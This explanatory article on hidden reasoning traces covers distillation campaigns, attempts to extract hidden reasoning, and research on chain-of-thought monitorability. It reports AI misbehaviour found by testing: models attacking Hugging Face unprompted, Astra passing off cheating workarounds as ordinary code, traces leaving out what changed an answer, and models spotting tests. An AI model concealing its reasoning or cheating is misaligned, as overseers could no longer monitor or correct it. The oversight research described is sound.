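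Some recent Claude models also write progress updates for the user between tool calls, describing what they have just found and will do next, much as gpt-oss does in its commentary channel. Developers can choose to receive these updates while the reasoning stays hidden, but they again get a summary of each one. Updates are easier to follow than a raw trace, but the model selects what they include.

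All three companies charge for the full trace, whatever the developer sees. Google's *Gemini thinking* includes a sample response to a puzzle about three people and three houses. The model used 297 tokens for its reasoning and 171 for its visible output, so reasoning made up 63% of the tokens charged at the output rate. Developers can see the total but can't check it by counting the tokens in the summary, which differs in length from the trace. If the model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, the developer may pay for the trace and get no answer.

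### Why developers receive text they cannot read

Hiding the trace causes a problem when a model uses tools, because the model needs its earlier reasoning back after every tool call. With an open-weight model, the developer's software can resend the trace.

A company that hides the trace can keep it on its own servers and look it up when the next request arrives, as OpenAI and Google both do for customers who allow it. For customers who don't want their data stored, the company encrypts the trace so that only it can read it, then sends it to the developer's software, which stores it and returns it with the next request. The company then decrypts the trace and gives the original reasoning back to the model. OpenAI says this is the purpose of its encrypted reasoning, including for organisations in its "zero data retention" program.

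Anthropic puts the encrypted trace in a field called the signature. It also uses the signature to check that Claude wrote the block, so developers can't alter Claude's reasoning and have it continue from the new version. The s1 team was running its model itself, so it could add "Wait" to the end of a trace and have the model continue from there. Gemini 3 rejects a request if a required signature is missing, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*.

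In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also tied these blocks to the conversation that produced them. If a developer edits an earlier message, Anthropic's newest models may reject the request, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models lose the reasoning that came after the edit. This can cause unexpected problems even for developers with no interest in the trace. For example, an agent's software might shorten an old search result to save space, and the model would then lose the reasoning behind its current approach.

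Switching models can also remove reasoning from a conversation. On Anthropic's API, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to the stronger Fable 5.1, but loses it in the other direction. OpenAI likewise removes reasoning when a developer moves to a less capable model or a different model family, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. Only the company that encrypted the blocks can decrypt them, so a developer who switches from Claude to Gemini mid-task loses Claude's reasoning.

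### Should people see the trace?

Developers want the trace mainly to find errors. When an answer is wrong, the trace may show that the model overlooked an instruction or misunderstood what a tool returned. After Google's change, one developer told the forum that diagnosing failures had become guesswork, according to VentureBeat. Others had relied on traces to tune multi-step agents.

Agents make the case stronger because they can do damage before they give a final answer. O’Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that reading it can let someone stop the agent before it does something destructive. Few people would read hours of reasoning as it appears, but a second model could, as OpenAI's monitors do with its own models. Outside developers who receive only summaries from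 a hosted model can't set up such a monitor, so they have to trust the provider's monitoring or watch what the agent does.

O'Shei adds that users pay for these tokens. That alone is a weak argument, since customers pay for plenty of work they never see. It is stronger when the provider also decides how much reasoning to do, because the customer then can't tell whether a large bill came from a hard problem or from repetition like QwQ-32B-Preview's when asked for 2 + 3.

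Visible reasoning increases people's trust in a model, but that isn't clearly a reason to show it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, R1's traces made people more likely to accept its answers but no better at catching wrong ones. A trace may also omit what actually led the model to its answer, as Anthropic has found in its own tests. A long, careful-looking trace can therefore make people who can't check the steps too confident in the answer.

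Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the experiment with R1's traces, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces and that R1 had written 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He thinks summaries are probably easier to understand, but asks how well they reflect what the model did. He compares them to a teacher who solves a problem after many false starts and then gives students a tidier explanation, which may teach the solution very well but poorly reflects how the teacher found it.

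These findings concern people who can't check the steps, so they are weak evidence about developers. A developer who wrote the prompt knows what the model was supposed to do, and often only needs to find where it did something else. The trace can help with this even if it is an incomplete account of the model's reasoning. If the model misquotes an instruction in its trace, the developer has a clue and can test it by rewording the prompt.

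Another reason to hide the trace is that it may contain harmful or private material. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss not to show raw traces to their users, because the model may write harmful text or repeat confidential instructions in them. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to offer a 10% discount first and never more than 20%. The answer may mention only the 10% offer, while the trace reveals the 20% limit.

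This is a good reason for the shop to hide the trace from its customers, but not a reason to hide it from the shop, which wrote the instructions and already knows them. With gpt-oss, OpenAI gives developers the full trace, partly for analysis and safety research, and lets them decide what to show their users. With its hosted models, it withholds the trace from developers too.

Fear of imitation explains the difference better. Competitors can open developer accounts, so a company that wants to hide its traces from them has to hide them from nearly every customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats copying through reasoning traces as one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Selective access, which Anthropic offered through its sales team in 2025, would meet many developers' needs at less risk, although it favours large customers over independent programmers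 and researchers.

### What each provider shows in late 2026

The three largest American providers have adopted almost identical practices. The table shows what developers receive from these providers' hosted models and from the two open-weight examples. OpenAI may require organisations to verify their identity before they can get summaries from its latest models.

| Models | Raw trace | Summary | How reasoning carries over to the next request |
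|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 5 and later | No | On request | The developer returns an encrypted block |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 models | No | On request | OpenAI stores it, or the developer returns an encrypted block |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | No | On request | Google stores it, or the developer returns an encrypted block |
| gpt-oss | Yes | None built in | As plain text during tool use, until the final answer |
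| QwQ-32B | Yes | None built in | The template drops it after each answer |

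## Copying models through their traces, 2025 to 2026

Companies hide raw traces partly to stop competitors from training on them. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, is ordinary practice, and DeepSeek used it to make R1's six smaller versions. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a rival model on another company's outputs in violation of that company's terms of use. One Chinese company was suspected of this in January 2025, and by September 2026 the US government was accusing six.

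### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

An AIME answer contains at most about 10 bits of information and doesn't show the student, the model being trained, how the teacher found it. A trace breaks the work into small steps, and the student can learn to predict each one from the text before it. A trace also includes the checking and false starts that people usually leave out of written solutions, so the student can learn how to notice that an approach has failed and what to do next.

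Training a model on answers without reasoning traces can make it worse. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, and its MATH-500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. They think Qwen had already optimised the model for that test, so other models might lose less.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November 2026, reports a test of how much a student model can learn from summaries of a teacher model's traces. The teacher, a model of GPT-6 Astra's class, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of the student on the summaries and another on the exact traces, then gave both a little reinforcement learning. The scores below come from an article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). ExploitBench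 measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Token budget | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
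| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on exact traces did better on both tests when the reasoning budget was large. It did worse on ExploitBench when the budget was small, probably because a student that has learned to reason at great length does badly when it has to stop early.

After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries reached 73% of the score of the student trained on exact traces on ExploitBench, and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. These percentages overstate what the summaries taught, because both students started with the same abilities and received the same extra training. OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces limits how much ability another developer can copy. Its experiment supports this for long security tasks, but it used only one student model and one training procedure. OpenAI says it will test others.

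### DeepSeek and the OpenAI answers in its data

OpenAI began to suspect DeepSeek of copying its models in January 2025, when R1 was released. Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, White House AI adviser David Sacks told Fox News in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

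DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, and gave a fuller reply that September in the supplement to its *Nature* paper. Guo and colleagues say R1's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text, even in the final phase of pretraining, when developers often add specially prepared data.

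This is a credible explanation of how OpenAI's text got into the model, though outsiders can't check it without the training data. OpenAI's API did not return o1's raw traces, so the web pages and the data that Microsoft's researchers saw leaving the API probably contained few of them. R1-Zero's reasoning improved when DeepSeek rewarded it for right answers, and the same method worked on a Qwen model released before o1. DeepSeek may have benefited from OpenAI's answers, but the evidence that it copied R1's way of reasoning from OpenAI is weak.

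### Anthropic's accusations

OpenAI renewed its complaint in a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February 2026. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models and of disguising how it got access.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which claims that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

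| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, programming, vision | Request data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use | Request data and infrastructure; timing matched its product plans |

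Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its own campaign.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same operators. It used ordinary kinds of investigative evidence, which differed for each company. Only Anthropic and its partners hold the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check whether the accounts were matched to the right people.

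It is much less certain how much this helped the Chinese companies. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says that a third of this would exceed R1's whole fine-tuning set, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to one order of magnitude. Dividing the tokens equally among the companies is also misleading, because DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it got between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than it had used to fine-tune R1.

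CNAS concedes that nobody can yet measure how much distillation contributed. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and analysts have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming. Those might be the easiest skills to copy, but they are also the ones a company short of computing power would choose to develop. CNAS argues that capable companies in a fierce market would not spend so much effort on distillation if it didn't work. That is reasonable evidence that it helped, but it doesn't show how much.

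### The US agencies' advisory

More accusations followed over the summer. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to CyberScoop. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House accused Moonshot of covert distillation in July, after the company released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot had not answered CyberScoop's request for comment when CyberScoop published its article on Kimi K3.

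In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. It says that they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost for V3 misleading because the figure excludes the cost of obtaining this data.

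The advisory lists a dozen American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "R1 and V3 models", but some of them came out after R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month after R1, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these two could have contributed only to later updates of R1 and V3. The listed models that existed when R1 came out in January 2025 belong to the GPT-4 family, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, and o1 is not on the list. The skills the agencies list, such as legal work, question answering and creative writing, are also not the ones R1 became known for.

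The advisory is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek built the original R1 from the traces of American models, whatever the company did later. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose traces anyone can read without bypassing restrictions.

### OpenAI's report on Moonshot

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped a coordinated campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and had grown by 24 and 25 July, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation by 28 July, and it had identified 15,000 suspicious users by then. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI says that the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or get direct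 access to stored conversations. Outside researchers also recovered hidden traces from commercial models in 2026.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence and declined to add any "for security reasons". This makes its accusation harder to assess than the one in February, when Anthropic at least said what kind of records pointed to Moonshot. The two accusations are consistent, but outsiders can't tell how independent they are, since the companies share information about such campaigns.

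The 16,000 prompts were attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. Even a few thousand traces could be useful, since s1 was trained on only 1,000. But the busiest days came after Moonshot released Kimi K3, so traces taken then could have helped only a later model.

### What is lawful

Anthropic and the US agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, and it is not unlawful in itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* counts it as authorised when a company distils its own models or when an open model's licence permits it, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does.

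Most of the conduct alleged against the Chinese companies is a breach of contract. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it says the accounts broke this restriction and its terms of service. Opening accounts under false identities may also break the law. Just Security argues that the US government could respond with its existing legal powers.

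In April 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish unauthorised distillation by foreign companies, according to CNAS. In November OpenAI was still asking for a law letting the government impose sanctions. On 20 November it also tightened its own rules, 日本時事新聞 reports. Customers may not use its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model, or try to extract hidden reasoning, even on someone else's behalf. Companies that resell direct access now need OpenAI's approval.

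### Defences and their cost

OpenAI trains its models on past attacks to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. The models still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check users' messages and the model's replies. OpenAI also ties each encrypted trace to its conversation. Other systems look for groups of accounts that act together, and OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026).

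In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the trace from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For traces from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Six AI models carried out the attacks, adapting their tactics along the way, with access only to what an outside user would see.

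At a success rate of 54.0%, someone who wanted 1,000 traces would need about 1,850 attempts. At 0.2% they would need 500,000, which would be expensive and much easier to notice. But these are averages over the attacks that OpenAI's attackers thought of, and a competitor needs only one new method that works. The two rates also come from different models with different defences, so comparing them can't show which change made the difference.

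Anthropic reported similar progress in October. It said new classifiers had cut the reasoning that outsiders extracted through its own services by a factor of between 10 and more than 100, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It acknowledged that some developers had to change their software and that customers still paid for blocked requests. OpenAI gave no figure for wrongly blocked requests, according to 日本時事新聞.

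*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies another approach, rewriting traces so that a student model learns less from them. The US agencies likewise advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse output without knowing why, whereas a customer who was refused would at least know that something was wrong.

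### Whether hiding the trace works

Two papers from 2026 found that the output companies still show is enough to train a student model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, without its hidden traces, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 52.4% on MATH-500. The same model scored 16.4% when fine-tuned directly on those answers and summaries.

The 36-point gap exaggerates the gain. Shao and colleagues had measured the same Llama model at 36.8% on MATH-500 with no extra training, so the direct method seems to have made it worse. The real improvement was probably nearer 16 points, which is still substantial. In some experiments, Zhang and colleagues' students even did better than students trained on the teacher's real traces, which contain dead ends.

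*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that final responses alone can be useful training data, and that its method also works on model families it was not developed on.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI trained its student on unaltered summaries, and a determined competitor could probably make better use of them. The summaries are also fairly detailed. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's had a median length of about 592 tokens, and that the traces were typically about four times as long. But Zhang's team tested small students, mainly on exam problems and short programs. A summary of a security task that takes hundreds of thousands of tokens may well lose more of the important detail.

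Much of the copying that Anthropic described works without the hidden traces. A developer can use Claude to grade another model's answers or to write new training tasks. When Claude works as a programming agent, the customer can see its commands and code, which were what MiniMax mainly wanted. Hiding the trace makes copying slower and less complete, particularly on long tasks, but does not prevent it. The underlying problem, described in *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026), is that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate.

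### Safety and the customer's record

The providers say they are protecting public safety as well as their investment. A copied model may acquire skills in hacking or biology without the original's training to refuse dangerous requests, and if its maker publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic adds that distillation lets Chinese companies undermine the purpose of US chip export controls. The danger is real, but a skilled open-weight model with weak safeguards is just as dangerous if its developer trained it without copying another model. The argument also serves the providers' commercial interests.

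O'Shei objects to treating traces like a company's secret weights, arguing that customers pay for the traces and need them to monitor agents. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a similar tension between preventing misuse of AI models and keeping them easy to use.

OpenAI's experiment supports hiding some traces more than hiding all of them. OpenAI trained the student models on programming and defensive security work, then tested them on closely related skills, so the experiment doesn't show that an invoice-processing agent's traces would help anyone attack a computer. A policy like Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which hid only the parts of traces that touched on dangerous subjects, would address much of the safety concern and leave most customers with their record. But it would also let competitors train on everything else.

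## How much of the computation the trace records, 2025 to 2026

Competitors want raw traces to train on, and safety teams want them for monitoring. How much either can learn depends on how much of the model's computation the trace records. Researchers ask three separate questions about this:

- Can a person read it? R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was hard to follow, although it often led to right answers.
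- Is it faithful to what actually led the model to its answer? A model may choose an answer for one reason and write a fluent argument based on another.
- Does the model need it? Researchers can test this by turning the trace off. Qwen3, for example, needed its trace for AIME's maths problems but hardly at all for Arena-Hard's general requests.

A trace for 2 + 3 may be perfectly clear and accurate even though the model could have answered without it.

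### Hints that the trace leaves out

Nobody can yet look inside a large model and read off why it chose an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic got around this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by supplying a reason themselves and checking whether the trace mentioned it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option.
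3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model is asked which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, and it correctly answers carbon dioxide. The researchers add a note that a professor thinks it is nitrogen, and the model switches to nitrogen. The trace counts as faithful if it includes the professor's opinion as a reason, but unfaithful if the only reason it gives is that nitrogen is common in planetary atmospheres, because the note changed the answer.

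Some answers also change by chance, since the model picks its tokens with some randomness. Suppose that on questions with four options, the model switches to the hinted option 200 times and to the other two options 20 times in total. That is about 10 chance switches per option, so about 10 of the 200 were probably chance too. If 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint, the corrected rate is 50/190, or 26%, instead of 25%. The Anthropic team made a similar correction.

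Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on GPQA's hard science questions than on MMLU's easier ones. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to a lack of space.

These results mean that a developer can't rule out an influence on the answer just because it doesn't appear in the trace. They don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's traces are false, because the percentages cover only questions where a hint changed the answer, and a trace that omits the hint may still contain real working.

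### When the model needs the text

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, objected in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that these hints were so easy to use that a model didn't need to write about them. It could simply copy an option from its prompt. METR repeated the test with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in the trace, and the traces then almost always revealed the hint.

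The transformer's design helps explain the difference. During each pass, computation moves from the lower layers to the upper ones. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an upper layer's result can influence lower layers at later positions only through the tokens the model has written. So if a task needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, the model has to write out some of the intermediate results.

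In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable traces offer a unique but perhaps fragile opportunity for AI safety. They accepted that monitoring traces would miss some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor traces.

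METR's reply holds only for tasks that are too hard for the model to do without a trace, and fewer tasks are that hard as models improve. For example, a later model may solve in a single step a problem that R1 had to work through in writing.

### Why companies avoid scoring the trace

OpenAI tried rewarding or punishing a model for the content of its trace and found that this can make the trace less informative (*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, 2025). Several companies therefore try to score only the model's answers and actions. Pachocki explains that if developers never score the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to keep its aims out of the trace. He says this was the main reason OpenAI hid o1's trace in 2024, and that preventing distillation was secondary.

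The rule against scoring traces is hard to keep. OpenAI found that it had accidentally scored traces while training some of its models, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence largely reassuring and said it removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic made a similar mistake, according to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

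Even without accidents, the line between reasoning and output has become less clear, because an agent's reasoning is mixed with its tool calls and its messages to people and other models. Pachocki says developers have to supervise many of these messages and calls, and the same parameters produce the reasoning between them.

Training might also be able to make traces more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for traces with high mutual information with their output. Mutual information measures how much reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. For example, if four answers are equally likely, a reader starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and a trace that reveals the answer removes both. This reward requires no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one.

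The researchers first made three models' traces harder to monitor, each in a different way. The new training then improved all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces were undamaged. However, a trace can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it. In the Mars example, a trace that contained an argument for nitrogen and no mention of the professor would still score well.

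### Running the same layers again

A company can also change how much the model needs to write. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its stack of layers once. In a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, some layers run several times before the model produces the next token, and each run starts from the result of the last one. This lets the model do more computation per token without more parameters.

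Suppose a network has 80 layers and the middle 40 run three times. Each token then passes through 20 + 120 + 20 = 160 layers, so a chain of 16,000 operations that would need 200 tokens without the repetition can fit into 100. If the middle layers ran 100 times, each token would pass through 4,040 layers, and the same chain would fit into four tokens.

The intermediate results between loops are long lists of numbers that people can't read. Researchers call reasoning done mainly in this form "neuralese". A little looping is much like adding layers, which companies have always done, but a lot could make the written trace almost unnecessary.

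### What OpenAI confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, that the model used recurrent depth and would reveal less of its thinking. The article said this wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried that developers would take the technique much further.

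Pachocki answered on X about four hours later. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023. He said he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting".

In that post, Pachocki did not say whether Astra used recurrence. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that he did not deny it, and that OpenAI referred further questions back to the post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. That comes close to confirming that Astra used it. But Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still wrote of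 architecture "rumors" on 9 September, and in December other writers still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

OpenAI has confirmed a limit on Astra's depth, and its staff have said that the model does not use neuralese. The company has not explained which layers repeat, if any, or how often. But if each step is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, Astra must write out much of its reasoning on long problems.

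### The researchers' objections

Before Pachocki replied, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Their concern followed an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said that it had relied heavily on the traces and that reasoning hidden inside the network would have greatly undermined it.

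Pachocki's figure changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true" but later called the small increase in depth "great news". A researcher who posts as xuan had argued from the start that people were overreacting, because recurrent depth does not eliminate the trace. She said she would change her mind if Astra ran about 100 passes before each token.

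The remaining objection is about precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but warned that other companies might go further, and urged him to help set an industry standard. His fear is reasonable because each extra loop may make a model a little better or cheaper, and no single increase has to look dangerous. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but this is weak protection because the card doesn't state the limit.

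### Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

The system card gives better evidence about Astra's traces than the argument over its architecture does. OpenAI used tests from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), in which one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some of these tests resemble Anthropic's hint experiment in that OpenAI changes something in the task and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor identifies which steps the model took, or judges whether its output has some property that OpenAI can check, such as cheating on a programming task.

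The score is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that identifies 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

Under ordinary conditions, in which OpenAI did nothing to encourage the model to mislead the monitor, the average results were as follows.

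| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| The trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and answers | Higher |
| The trace, actions and answers | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the fall came from shorter traces. Astra wrote less than Sol at the same effort setting and more often produced an empty or nearly empty trace, which left the monitor little to read. At medium effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, the gap was much smaller for longer traces.

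Astra still lagged on two tests, though, even with long traces. One involved destructive actions and the other health questions that included a patient's opinion. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in the trace looked unrelated to the change. Anthropic had found the same failure with hints in 2025. On some programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more plainly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

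On the patient-opinion test and a version of GPQA, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than Sol's did. OpenAI counts this as a clear improvement in faithfulness. It helps users because they can read the answer but not the raw trace.

An action log can't always replace the trace. If a model deletes a database, the log shows it whatever the model was thinking. But if a model does poor work on purpose, the log may look the same as it would after an honest failure, and only the trace might show the difference.

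The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release, found that Astra's traces were written in a more compressed style than those of Sol or GPT-5.5. Testers could generally follow the raw reasoning, but more phrases had no clear meaning. The institute had tested single exchanges, and preliminary evidence suggested that the traces might be harder to read later in a long task. Monitoring through summaries is also a problem because up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

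With reasoning turned off, Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. The institute measured this with a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve the maths problems that the model gets right half the time. Without a trace, Astra's horizon was roughly ten times that of earlier OpenAI models. The institute warned that the figure might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

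### Why the traces record less

In the system card, OpenAI said it was quite confident that architecture changes had not caused Astra's greater ability to follow instructions about what its trace should contain. It was also fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the traces during training. In an essay published three days later, Pachocki gave three causes of the wider decline: reasoning is increasingly mixed with supervised communication and tool use, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

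*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* doubts that rising ability explains everything. Based on the earlier trend, its author would have expected a model as capable as Astra to have a no-trace horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but the measured horizon was about 30 minutes. The essay also notes that control over the trace increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that such training reduced it. Something else may have changed, and the essay suggests recurrent depth and accidental pressure on the trace as possible causes. It adds that OpenAI's own explanation, rising ability, would be the worst news, because a training mistake can be corrected, whereas every company is trying to build more capable models.

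Recurrence alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in time horizon if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. But time horizon need not rise in proportion to depth, so recurrence could still have a substantial effect. Only OpenAI could test this directly, by training similar models with and without the loops.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supported each side. Base models that predict text better can do more without a trace, as Pachocki had said, but some changes in architecture also let models do more without one. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls the ability to work without a trace and the ability to control it imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can use the trace. It still expects traces to become less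 useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

The link with pretraining is hard for companies to avoid, because the basic aim of pretraining is to predict text better. On 5 December, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and asked every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has done, how its base models' predictions relate to what its finished models can do without a trace. That would at least let outsiders check whether a new model had departed from the trend.

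### Models that recognise a test

Developers can still learn things from traces that they can't learn from actions, such as whether a model thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra for OpenAI and found that it expressed this suspicion in 41.1% of samples at the extra-high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in the same tests was not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

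Such counts include only the suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI revised its system card on 9 September to make this clearer in a section on reasoning about grading and monitoring. The count could fall if a later model recognises tests just as often but needs fewer words to act on its suspicion.

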